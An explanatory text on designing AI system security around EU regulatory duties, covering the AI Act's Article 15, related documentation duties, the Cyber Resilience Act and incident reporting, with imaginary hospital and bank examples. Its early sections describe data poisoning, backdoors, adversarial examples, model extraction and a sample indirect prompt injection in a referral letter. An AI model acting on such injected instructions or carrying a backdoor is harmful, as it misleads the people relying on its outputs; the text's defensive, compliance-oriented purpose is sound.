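# Designing security for AI systems around regulatory duties

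## What does it mean to design AI security with regulation in mind?

Designing AI security with regulation in mind means choosing an AI system's defences together with the evidence that will show an outside authority how well they work. Attackers can corrupt the data a system learns from, feed it inputs crafted to produce errors, or extract secrets from it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against such attacks (Article 15) and to document how they did it. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is used in a listed sensitive area such as biometrics or the administration of justice.

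Designing AI security with regulation in mind means building defenses that stop attacks and being able to show a regulator that the maker found the risk and dealt with it. A team can build an excellent filter against corrupted data but keep no record of what the filter removed, which leaves the regulator with nothing to assess. Another team can have complete documentation for a filter that any informed attacker could get around.

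A mathematical proof of security would satisfy both the engineer and the regulator. Some modern cryptography comes with such proofs, but machine learning mostly lacks them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, report that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used algorithms, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. Many of these defences fail under serious attack. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences against crafted inputs, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC concede in their draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. Engineer and regulator therefore both have to deal with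 residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the maker has put its security controls in place and that someone has to accept. Security controls are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack.

### What attackers can damage

Security specialists group harms under three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised people can use a system when they need it.

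An imaginary company sells hospitals software that reads chest scans and flags the urgent ones. Leaking either the patient scans used in training or the model's parameters, the numbers it learned, would breach confidentiality. If an attacker can make the software miss a collapsed lung, integrity has failed. If the attacker can make it flag so many healthy patients that radiologists switch it off, availability has failed, even though the servers are still running.

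**Data poisoning** is the manipulation of training data to make a model misbehave. In an early demonstration against spam filters, researchers wrote training emails labeled "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as suspicious and blocked genuine messages. Monitoring a model's accuracy will usually catch such widespread damage, but it is much less likely to catch a backdoor, where the attacker adds a small pattern to some training samples so that the model errs only when that pattern appears in an input. Poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker needs influence over training. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, all involved models that their owners kept updating with new outside data.

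**Model poisoning** is tampering with a pre-trained component that a developer then builds into a system. The scan company might start from an image model bought from a supplier, where an intruder had altered it to perform badly on one class of disease. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model or its parameters. This includes attacks on federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model and a few send malicious ones. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness against poisoned supply chains a critical open problem.

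An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model produce a wrong output. Using one is called evasion. The standard illustration is a stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed-limit sign because it has stickers on it. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

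**Confidentiality attacks** extract training data, model parameters or other secrets, often through nothing more than a system's ordinary outputs. They come in several forms:

- In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. A competitor could do this to the scan software without ever seeing its parameters.
- In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have already seen, so an unusually small error is a clue. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.
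- In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a typical member of a class that the model recognises. With a face-recognition model, the result could be a picture resembling one of the people in its training set, although not an exact copy of any photograph.

A defence against one attack may not protect against another. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training to limit what an attacker can learn about any individual record. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model.

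**Prompt injection** affects systems that read language. The attacker puts instructions in the text to make the system depart from its intended use. CEN and CENELEC distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the system, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a document, web page or other material the system retrieves. For example, if a hospital used a language model to sort referral letters, an instruction in one letter to rank that patient first would be an indirect injection.

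The difficulty of each of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker knows. White-box attackers know everything about the model and its training data. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and look at outputs, but recent methods let them evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Engineers record such assumptions in a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and do. A test result means little without one, because "The scan software resisted our attacks" is a different claim if the testers had a normal hospital login than if they had the model's parameters.

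### Who answers for the system

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the published text of the AI Act's definitions, defines the legal roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the scan company. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, so each hospital is a deployer. A notified body is an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments, the procedures that show a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A market surveillance authority is the public body that checks products and enforces the rules after sale.

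The provider is responsible for most of the security work, but whoever trained a pre-trained component holds the evidence about it. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers must set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that builds on an exempt component may have to find its own evidence that nobody tampered with it.

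The same amendments changed who enforces the rules for some systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. It is also the sole supervisor of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Several exceptions apply to systems built on a company's own model, including those related to regulated products, so national authorities would still supervise scan software sold as a medical device.

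### How EU product law works

The AI Act follows a pattern the EU already used for other products, in which legislators write broad requirements and experts in standards bodies work out the technical detail. A law that requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity can remain valid for years, whereas a list of approved defences would go out of date quickly.

Harmonised standards link regulatory duties to security design. They are European technical standards that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose another route, but they then have to show on their own that they meet those requirements. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's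 Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption, since nobody could check compliance with it. The JRC also wanted risk management standards to yield "documented evidence" that providers had identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, which is almost exactly what regulators ask about.

Before a system is sold, the provider draws up technical documentation and the system undergoes a conformity assessment. The documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to judge it for themselves. Depending on the product, either the provider or a notified body carries out the assessment. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, the provider follows that legislation's procedure, which then also covers the AI requirements. Some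 product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that also cover all the AI requirements.

This makes it important to have standards, but they have been slow to arrive. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the draft on cybersecurity went out for comment only in May 2026. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, one reason it gave was that the delay in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

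A provider that passes the assessment fixes the CE marking to the product as its declaration of conformity. It must then monitor how the system performs in use, under a plan that belongs to the technical documentation, and report serious incidents. It must also watch for what the Act calls a substantial modification, a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. This rule particularly matters to security teams because they change their defences whenever attackers find a way past them. A provider that describes its expected retraining and updates in the first assessment has more room to respond to attacks later.

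### Three ways of working

Suppose the scan company retrains its model every three months on images from partner hospitals. It worries that someone with a stolen account could slip altered images into the training data.

In a company that builds security first and documents it later, engineers write a filter for unusual images, test it until they trust it, and release the product. Eight months later, a colleague starts writing the technical documentation. By then the filter has changed twice, nobody kept the test images, and nobody remembers why the cut-off was set where it was. The defence may be good, but the company has to repeat the work to show it.

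A company that puts compliance first starts from a checklist. For the item on data poisoning, it buys a commercial detector for unusual data and files the vendor's description. For the item on accuracy monitoring, it relies on the monitoring it already does. But nobody has tried to build altered images that pass the detector, so the model could contain a backdoor even though the company has met both requirements.

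In joint design, the company chooses each control together with the evidence it will produce. Engineers and compliance staff begin with one threat model, the stolen account. They decide to accept only images with a signed record of origin, to test every retrained model on a fixed set of trusted scans, and to block release if errors exceed a preset limit. As they operate, these controls produce a log of image origins, a dated test result, and the name of the person who approved the release. The staff also record the gaps in the controls as residual risk. An attacker using a stolen account might be able to sign their own images, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could survive the test. These gaps give the company a reason to pay for a targeted attack exercise.

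Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, argue for something close to this. After reviewing more than 300 works on AI governance, they concluded that developers tend to treat governance as "an afterthought", and that this helps explain why defences don't keep up with new threats and why tests don't reflect real use. They want threat modelling and adaptive attack exercises before deployment, then logs of prompt injections and monitoring of attack success rates during use. They also want the results used in certification and procurement. Their survey makes a reasonable case that the problem exists, but it is weaker support for the remedy because it does not compare teams that work in different ways.

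"Governance-aware defence design" is a descriptive name for the joint approach. It has no agreed definition, and a company's claim to practise it does not mean the company has met any recognised standard.

A team that considers early what evidence an assessor will need may choose a different defence. Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, gives the team test results but no guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For some inputs, it comes with a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently small changes will not alter the result, which makes it easier to defend to an assessor. But a sticker on a stop sign may well be too large a change for the guarantee to cover.

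The main hazard of designing security and compliance together is that a team may come to prefer whatever is easiest to document. In differential privacy, for example, the formal guarantee can differ greatly from the actual protection. The
strength of the guarantee depends on a number, ε. In the simplest version of the definition, one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61, which gives a factor of roughly 330 million. The actual leakage may be far smaller than that worst case, but this can't be established from ε alone, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend also attacking the trained model to measure what it leaks.

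## What does the EU AI Act require a high-risk system to withstand?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand both accidents, such as faults and bad inputs, and deliberate attacks. It lists several attacks but no particular defences. It also sets no minimum level of protection, so the provider must work out how much is enough and, under other articles, show its reasoning. The July 2026 amendments changed several of those other articles and postponed the main duties, but did not change the wording of Article 15.

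### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Accuracy is roughly how often a system gets the answer right, robustness is how well it copes with faults and unusual conditions, and cybersecurity is how well it resists deliberate interference. The appropriate level depends on the use. If the scan company's software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, a patient whose collapsed lung it misses waits some hours longer. If the company sold the same model for sending patients home without a radiologist looking at their scans, it would need much stronger protection.

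Article 15(2) obliges the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which is covered only as one of "any other relevant performance metrics". Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

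Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The required technical and organisational measures may include backups and fail-safe plans. A simple fail-safe for the scan software could be to put a patient at the top of the queue when it can't read their image, instead of guessing. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs come back as inputs. For example, if radiologists look harder at the scans the software flags and the company then trains on their findings, the new model will be trained on data that confirms the old flags and omits the cases the old model missed.

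Paragraph 5, the security provision, starts with a general duty to make the system resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". A filter that blocks altered training images only covers prevention. The scan company also needs ways to notice that a poisoned image got through, return hospitals to an earlier model, and find the image before the next retraining.

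Some attacks fit paragraph 5 awkwardly. Copying the scan model through its outputs does not alter its use, outputs or performance, so the general duty seems not to cover model theft, although the list of attacks does. Recital 76, which is explanatory and not binding, narrows the gap by adding attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". Prompt injection appears in neither text, but an attacker who uses it is plainly trying to alter a system's outputs.

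Insiders are harder to classify. A thief using a stolen hospital account is an unauthorised third party, but a hospital employee who uploads altered images from their own account may be authorised and arguably isn't a third party. The scan company would be unwise to rely on that reading, because its risk management duty covers foreseeable risks whoever causes them.

### The duties that produce evidence

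Article 15 describes a property of the system. Five neighbouring duties cover what the provider has to analyse, write down and keep watching.

The first requirement is risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them and adopt measures against them. It must repeat this throughout the system's lifecycle as new data come in. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and use mitigation, instructions and training for the risks that remain. So if signed image records would reduce a known poisoning risk, the scan company can't just warn about it in the manual. The security team therefore needs a threat model that links each attack to the harm it could do to a patient and to the control the team chose against it.

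Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The scan team might write down that an attacker with an ordinary hospital login and 1,000 queries should succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts to make the software miss a collapsed lung. If the team runs the attacks first, sees a success rate of 4% and then sets the threshold at 5%, it has not met the requirement, even if 5% is reasonable. Someone must then judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 sets no criteria for "acceptable" and does not specify who decides, so the team should produce a signed statement of what risk remains and why the company accepts it.

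An assessor will look for all this in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, and its entry on security consists of the words "cybersecurity measures put in place". Other entries are more demanding. They include:

- where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned them
- any pre-trained components, and how the provider used or modified them
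- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- changes the provider planned in advance, such as quarterly retraining, and how it will keep the system compliant through them
- decisions about trade-offs between requirements.

The entry on trade-offs matters for security because adversarial training, for example, can make a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary scans. The file has to record how the company chose between robustness and accuracy. Smaller companies may give the required information on a simplified form, which the European Union amendments require notified bodies to accept.

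The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, and to support post-market monitoring and the deployer's own monitoring. Article 12 prescribes log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Security teams at providers of other systems have to decide for themselves which events to log. These should include a burst of near-identical scans from one account, because someone may be searching for an image that the software misreads. A log could satisfy Article 12 and still miss slow copying of the model, because "risk" here means risk to interests such as health, safety and fundamental rights, and theft mainly harms the company.

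Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a quality management system, which means written policies, procedures and instructions for how the company works. Security work falls under several of the system's thirteen minimum elements, including design control, data management, testing and the handling of modifications, although cybersecurity has no heading of its own. The security team has to write procedures that somebody else could follow, covering who may approve a retrained model, when the attack tests have to run again, and what happens if a supplier reports a compromised component. A small company may scale these down to its size, provided it keeps the rigour that compliance requires.

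After sale, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system. Under the provision, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, this system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether it still complies. The provider can't just wait for complaints. Security can also fall below an appropriate level even if the model doesn't change, because attackers' methods improve. The team's monitoring plan should therefore cover newly published attacks as well as data from hospitals, and set out when a new attack leads to a new test.

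### How much of this concerns AI risks?

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to measure how much of the Act's high-risk requirements addresses risks specific to AI and how much concerns process and paperwork. They divided Articles 8 to 15 into the smallest units that carry an obligation, splitting at numbered points, separate blocks of text and each new "shall", "must" or "may". This gave 111 candidates, which they reduced to 87 requirements by removing the four in Article 8 (which only points to the other articles), seven permissions, six statements that place no duty on providers or deployers, and seven introductory sentences.

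Four raters sorted the 87 requirements into three categories: addressing an AI-specific risk, running a process and producing a document. Raters could choose more than one category and scored their confidence in each choice as low (0.33), medium (0.66) or high (1). Each requirement went into the category with the highest total score.

| Article | Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documentation |
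|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Logging | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 31% of the requirements directly address an AI-specific risk. This percentage doesn't measure importance or effort, because the duty to resist attackers counts as much as the duty to print the provider's contact details. The more useful result is that none of the requirements in Article 9 directly address an AI-specific risk. The Act leaves providers to identify the specific risks themselves, and the risks it does name are a minimum.

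The raters also described in their own words the risk behind each requirement they had placed in the AI category. Two researchers merged these 107 labels into 40 risk sources: 17 about data, 13 about how people interact with the system, and 10 that are technical or security-related. Five of those ten come from the list in Article 15(5). The 40 don't explicitly include distribution shift, where real inputs drift away from the training data. A hospital could easily cause it by buying a new scanner, and the scan company still has to deal with it under Article 9.

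The classification is only moderately reliable. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 overall but 0.61 for the AI-risk category, where one pair reached only 0.46. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, so people with legal training might have sorted the requirements differently. The list also needs an update because it reflects the law as of May 2026. Three of its entries, on the leakage and misuse of sensitive information and unauthorised access to it, come from Article 10(5). The July amendments deleted that paragraph and moved its safeguards to a new Article 4a.

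Schnitzer and colleagues warn against using their list as a compliance checklist. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could truthfully answer yes to that item after a very weak test.

### Is the wording good enough?

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with machine learning research and identifies several legal problems.

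Critics object that the Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, whereas the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which created a framework for security certificates, uses "cybersecurity" for both. The mismatch makes the two laws harder to use together, and a team that finds a corrupted training image often can't tell at first whether a broken scanner or an intruder produced it. But the split has a good engineering reason. Random faults test how a system behaves in typical conditions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. A model may cope with a million random noise patterns and fail on one that an attacker calculated. The same provider has to meet both the robustness and cybersecurity requirements anyway.

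The split matters more because the two paragraphs are worded differently. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but simply "resilient" against attackers. It is hard to defend a literal reading, which would require best efforts against accidents and complete success against attackers, something nobody can deliver. Paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level, paragraph 5 ties solutions to the risks, and Article 9 accepts some residual risk.

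Nolte and colleagues also note that paragraph 4 mentions organisational measures and paragraph 5 does not. In practice the quality management system covers much of this gap, so a provider that neglected staff access rules would struggle to defend itself by citing the omission. The term "model flaws" is a worse drafting problem, because it ends a list of attacks but isn't an attack and could mean any defect. The sensible reading is a flaw that an attacker exploits, as in Schnitzer and colleagues' list.

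Another objection is that the law regulates systems, while researchers mostly test models. The scan company's system includes the model, the software that resizes images, the login page, the query limits and the radiologist who reads the result. A published result about a model's robustness therefore doesn't show whether the system complies. Query limits may protect a weak model from attacks that need many attempts, while a bug in the resizing step may undo the defences of a strong one. This seems to be mainly a shortcoming of the research, since patients depend on the whole system and the law is right to regulate it. But it leaves providers with fewer ready-made tests than the size of the research literature suggests.

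The role of accuracy is unclear too. Researchers commonly measure robustness as the accuracy that remains under disturbance, yet Article 15 lists accuracy and robustness as separate properties. If the scan software is right on 95% of ordinary images and 60% of attacked ones, it isn't obvious which paragraph of Article 15 covers the 60%. Accuracy in the narrow sense can also be nearly useless as a measure. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, software that never flags anyone is 98% accurate. The Act partly addresses this problem. It refers to "relevant" accuracy metrics, and Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system, so the company can and should report missed cases. The Act gives no guidance on how much accuracy a provider may give up for better security.

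The strongest objection may be that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". "Consistent" probably means that performance must not fall below a set level, since nobody would want it to forbid improvement, but the Act does not establish whether one bad month counts as a failure. The ambiguity of "lifecycle" has larger consequences. Articles 9 and 15 use that word, while Articles 12 and 72 refer to a system's "lifetime". One reading is that the lifecycle includes development and the lifetime begins with use, but neither word makes clear when the duty ends. If the scan company stops selling its software in 2030 and hospitals keep using it until 2036, it is unclear whether the company must defend it against new attacks for those six years. Article 72 makes it difficult to argue that responsibility stops at the sale, but it gives no end date.

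The argument for flexible wording is that Article 15 covers systems as varied as scan readers, biometric systems and tools for courts, so a fixed limit on successful attacks would be too strict for some and dangerously loose for others. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a way to make "appropriate" more specific. It draws on the "reasonably practicable" test from safety regulation, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth, and it would adjust controls to how severe and how uncertain the risk is. This approach works fairly well for ordinary hazards but is harder to apply to attackers, because a team seldom knows how likely an attack is and attackers adapt to whatever defence the team chooses.

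This argument supports leaving the level of protection open. It is a much weaker reason to leave terms such as "lifecycle" and "model flaws" undefined, because flexibility has no benefit there and two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Standards, or the Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, could settle most of these points without a change to the Act.

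### When the duties apply

The European Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation bears the date 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It sets two new dates for the high-risk duties:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas, instead of 2 August 2026
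- 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components, instead of 2 August 2027.

The scan software is a medical device, so the second date applies to it.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. When the European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it reported both problems, along with delays in designating the bodies that carry out conformity assessments.

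The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, Article 15 and most of the related duties. Post-market monitoring is in a different chapter and formally kept the earlier date. This probably makes little difference, since the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and template for monitoring plans, which leaves providers in the listed areas three months to use them.

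Article 15 will never apply directly to some products. The amendments moved machinery into a group of products for which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into sector law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can exempt them from individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where sector law protects people at least as well, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

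A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption spares companies from redoing finished products, but it could discourage security work, because a provider that redesigns an old model to resist a new attack may then have to meet all the new duties, which it could avoid by leaving the weakness in place.

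The standards are still behind schedule. Their original deadline was 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. The first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, came out only on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. In the meantime, national agencies have offered guidance, such as the non-binding *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor.

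The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are delayed again. If a provider has no harmonised standard to follow when its date arrives, Annex IV requires a detailed description of the solutions it adopted instead. The scan company would then have to use its own threat model and test results to argue that its protection is appropriate.

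## Which other security laws apply to the same system?

Several EU laws can apply to a high-risk AI system alongside the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the product, NIS2 and DORA cover the organisations that run it, and the GDPR covers the personal data in it. A company can often use the same security work for all of them. Incident reports are harder to combine, because each law has its own trigger, recipient and deadline.

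### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. This includes the manufacturer's remote computing if the product can't perform one of its functions without it (TechInformed, 2026). The CRA generally doesn't cover an online service sold on its own. Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for the listed sensitive areas begin.

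The CRA doesn't apply to the scan company's product, because it excludes medical devices. It also excludes motor vehicles covered by EU type-approval rules, certified aviation products, marine equipment, and products made only for defence or national security. This section therefore uses a second imaginary company, which sells credit-scoring software that banks install on their own servers. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the AI Act's listed areas, so both the AI Act and the CRA apply to this software.

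Article 12 of the CRA connects the two. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a reproduction of the legal text, gives three conditions under which a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act:

1. The product meets the CRA's security requirements for products, such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates.
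2. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities. It must keep a list of software components, fix flaws promptly, test regularly and give outsiders a way to report problems.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition is easy to miss, and a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) mentions only the first two. It matters because the CRA's list of requirements does not name data poisoning or adversarial examples. They appear only in a recital, as threats manufacturers should consider when assessing risks, so the credit-scoring company could encrypt every connection and patch every flaw within a day but still ship a poisoned model.

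The third condition closes that gap, but it also makes the shortcut less useful than it looks, because the company still has to demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires to count as meeting it. The shortcut mostly saves the company from preparing a second set of documents. The European Union copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) in July 2026 to make it more visible, and stated that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

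The CRA requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which fits machine learning badly because researchers know that crafted inputs can fool most models. The requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a sensible reading is that the company must deal with the weaknesses an attacker could use in practice. It is less clear whether a loan applicant who words an application to fool the model has "exploited a vulnerability" that the company must report. *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials wanted to clarify definitions and reporting duties, among other points. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the Commission aimed to adopt guidance by the end of 2026 on how the two laws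 interact.

Article 12 does not cover accuracy and robustness, which remain under the AI Act alone. If the credit-scoring company tests how its model copes with typing errors in application forms, the results help show compliance only with the AI Act. Tests with forms altered to fool the model can help show compliance with both laws.

### Who checks the product

The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the CRA's requirements too. For credit scoring, this means the provider assesses itself. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, that body can check both sets of requirements if it has also shown that it meets the CRA's criteria for assessors.

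Products that the CRA classes as important or critical are an exception. Important products include firewalls, password managers and biometric readers, and critical ones include smart cards and smart meter gateways. If the AI Act would let the provider self-assess such a product, the CRA's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements, while self-assessment is still enough for everything else. This would apply to an AI system that manages electricity supply from inside a smart meter gateway. Without this exception, adding high-risk AI to a security-critical product could have reduced outside scrutiny of its security. Products in the lower of the two "important" classes avoid the stricter procedure if the manufacturer fully applies the relevant harmonised standards.

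Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them and only once the scheme has been cited in the Official Journal. The first EU scheme, EUCC, evaluates products such as smart cards against general security criteria. An EUCC certificate could show that the hardware storing a model's parameters resists tampering, but not that the model resists poisoning.

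### Duties of the organisations that use it

NIS2 is an EU directive that requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and transport to manage cybersecurity risks. The required measures include backups, staff training, incident handling and supply-chain security, and senior management must approve them. The supply-chain requirement gives a water company, for example, a legal reason to ask its AI supplier about pre-trained components, even though NIS2 has no special rules for AI.

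Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's equivalent rules. DORA requires them to test their systems, keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers and include security terms in those contracts. The credit-scoring company may therefore first encounter DORA through demands from its customers.

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires anyone who processes personal data to have security appropriate to the risk. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. It also covers some attacks on models. For example, if an outsider extracts loan applicants' details from the scoring model's answers, this can be a personal data breach even though nobody entered the bank's database.

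These laws use similar language about "appropriate" measures, so one threat model and one set of tests can cover much of what they require. But their purposes differ. The bank's DORA file concerns whether the bank can keep operating, and its GDPR file concerns harm to the people in the data, so a copied model might not matter for either.

### When product law already protects people

Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to exempt regulated products from some AI Act requirements, which removes duplicate duties instead of only combining the paperwork. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and Articles 17 to 25, the latter ranging from quality management to supplier agreements. The Commission can grant an exemption only if sector law is at least as protective on the same point and the exemption does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

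A manufacturer cannot decide for itself that its sector law is good enough. The Commission must specify the systems, the duties and the conditions in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the law empowers it to adopt. Parliament or the Council can block these acts within three months.

The power covers only AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, so the credit-scoring company can't benefit from it. The CRA can't serve as the equivalent law either, because it is not on the AI Act's list of product laws. Article 12 therefore remains the only provision linking the CRA and the AI Act.

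Quality management is a likely candidate for a limitation, since many product laws already require it. Article 15 will be harder to limit, because a general duty to protect software against unauthorised access is not obviously equivalent to one that names data poisoning and adversarial examples. A broad reading of "equivalent" could remove the requirements that are specific to AI. Providers can already merge their risk and quality management files with those for sector law, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027.

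### One attack and nine reports

Suppose it is spring 2028 and all these laws apply. At 9:00 on a Monday, a bank discovers that an intruder has used a flaw in the credit-scoring software's upload page. The intruder has copied the files of 40,000 loan applicants and replaced the scoring model with one that approves applications from accomplices.

The bank classifies the incident as major at 11:00, so its first DORA notification is due at 15:00. It must notify the data protection authority by 9:00 on Thursday and send its supervisor a second DORA report that afternoon. The final DORA report is due a month later.

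The bank has also called the software company. By 17:00 on Monday the company has confirmed that someone is exploiting the flaw. It then has until 17:00 on Tuesday to send an early warning under the CRA and until 17:00 on Thursday to send a fuller notification. It releases a patch on Friday and has 14 days from then to file its final report.

Three weeks later, the bank's analysts notice that the replaced model also rejected nearly every applicant with a foreign-sounding name. If this breached discrimination law, it is a "serious incident" under Article 73 of the AI Act. The bank must immediately tell the software company and the market surveillance authority, which for banks is usually the financial supervisor. The software company then has at most 15 days to file its own report.

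The two companies have now sent nine reports about one intrusion, not counting messages to customers. NIS2 reporting did not apply because the victim was a bank. The table shows the main rules.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What to include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
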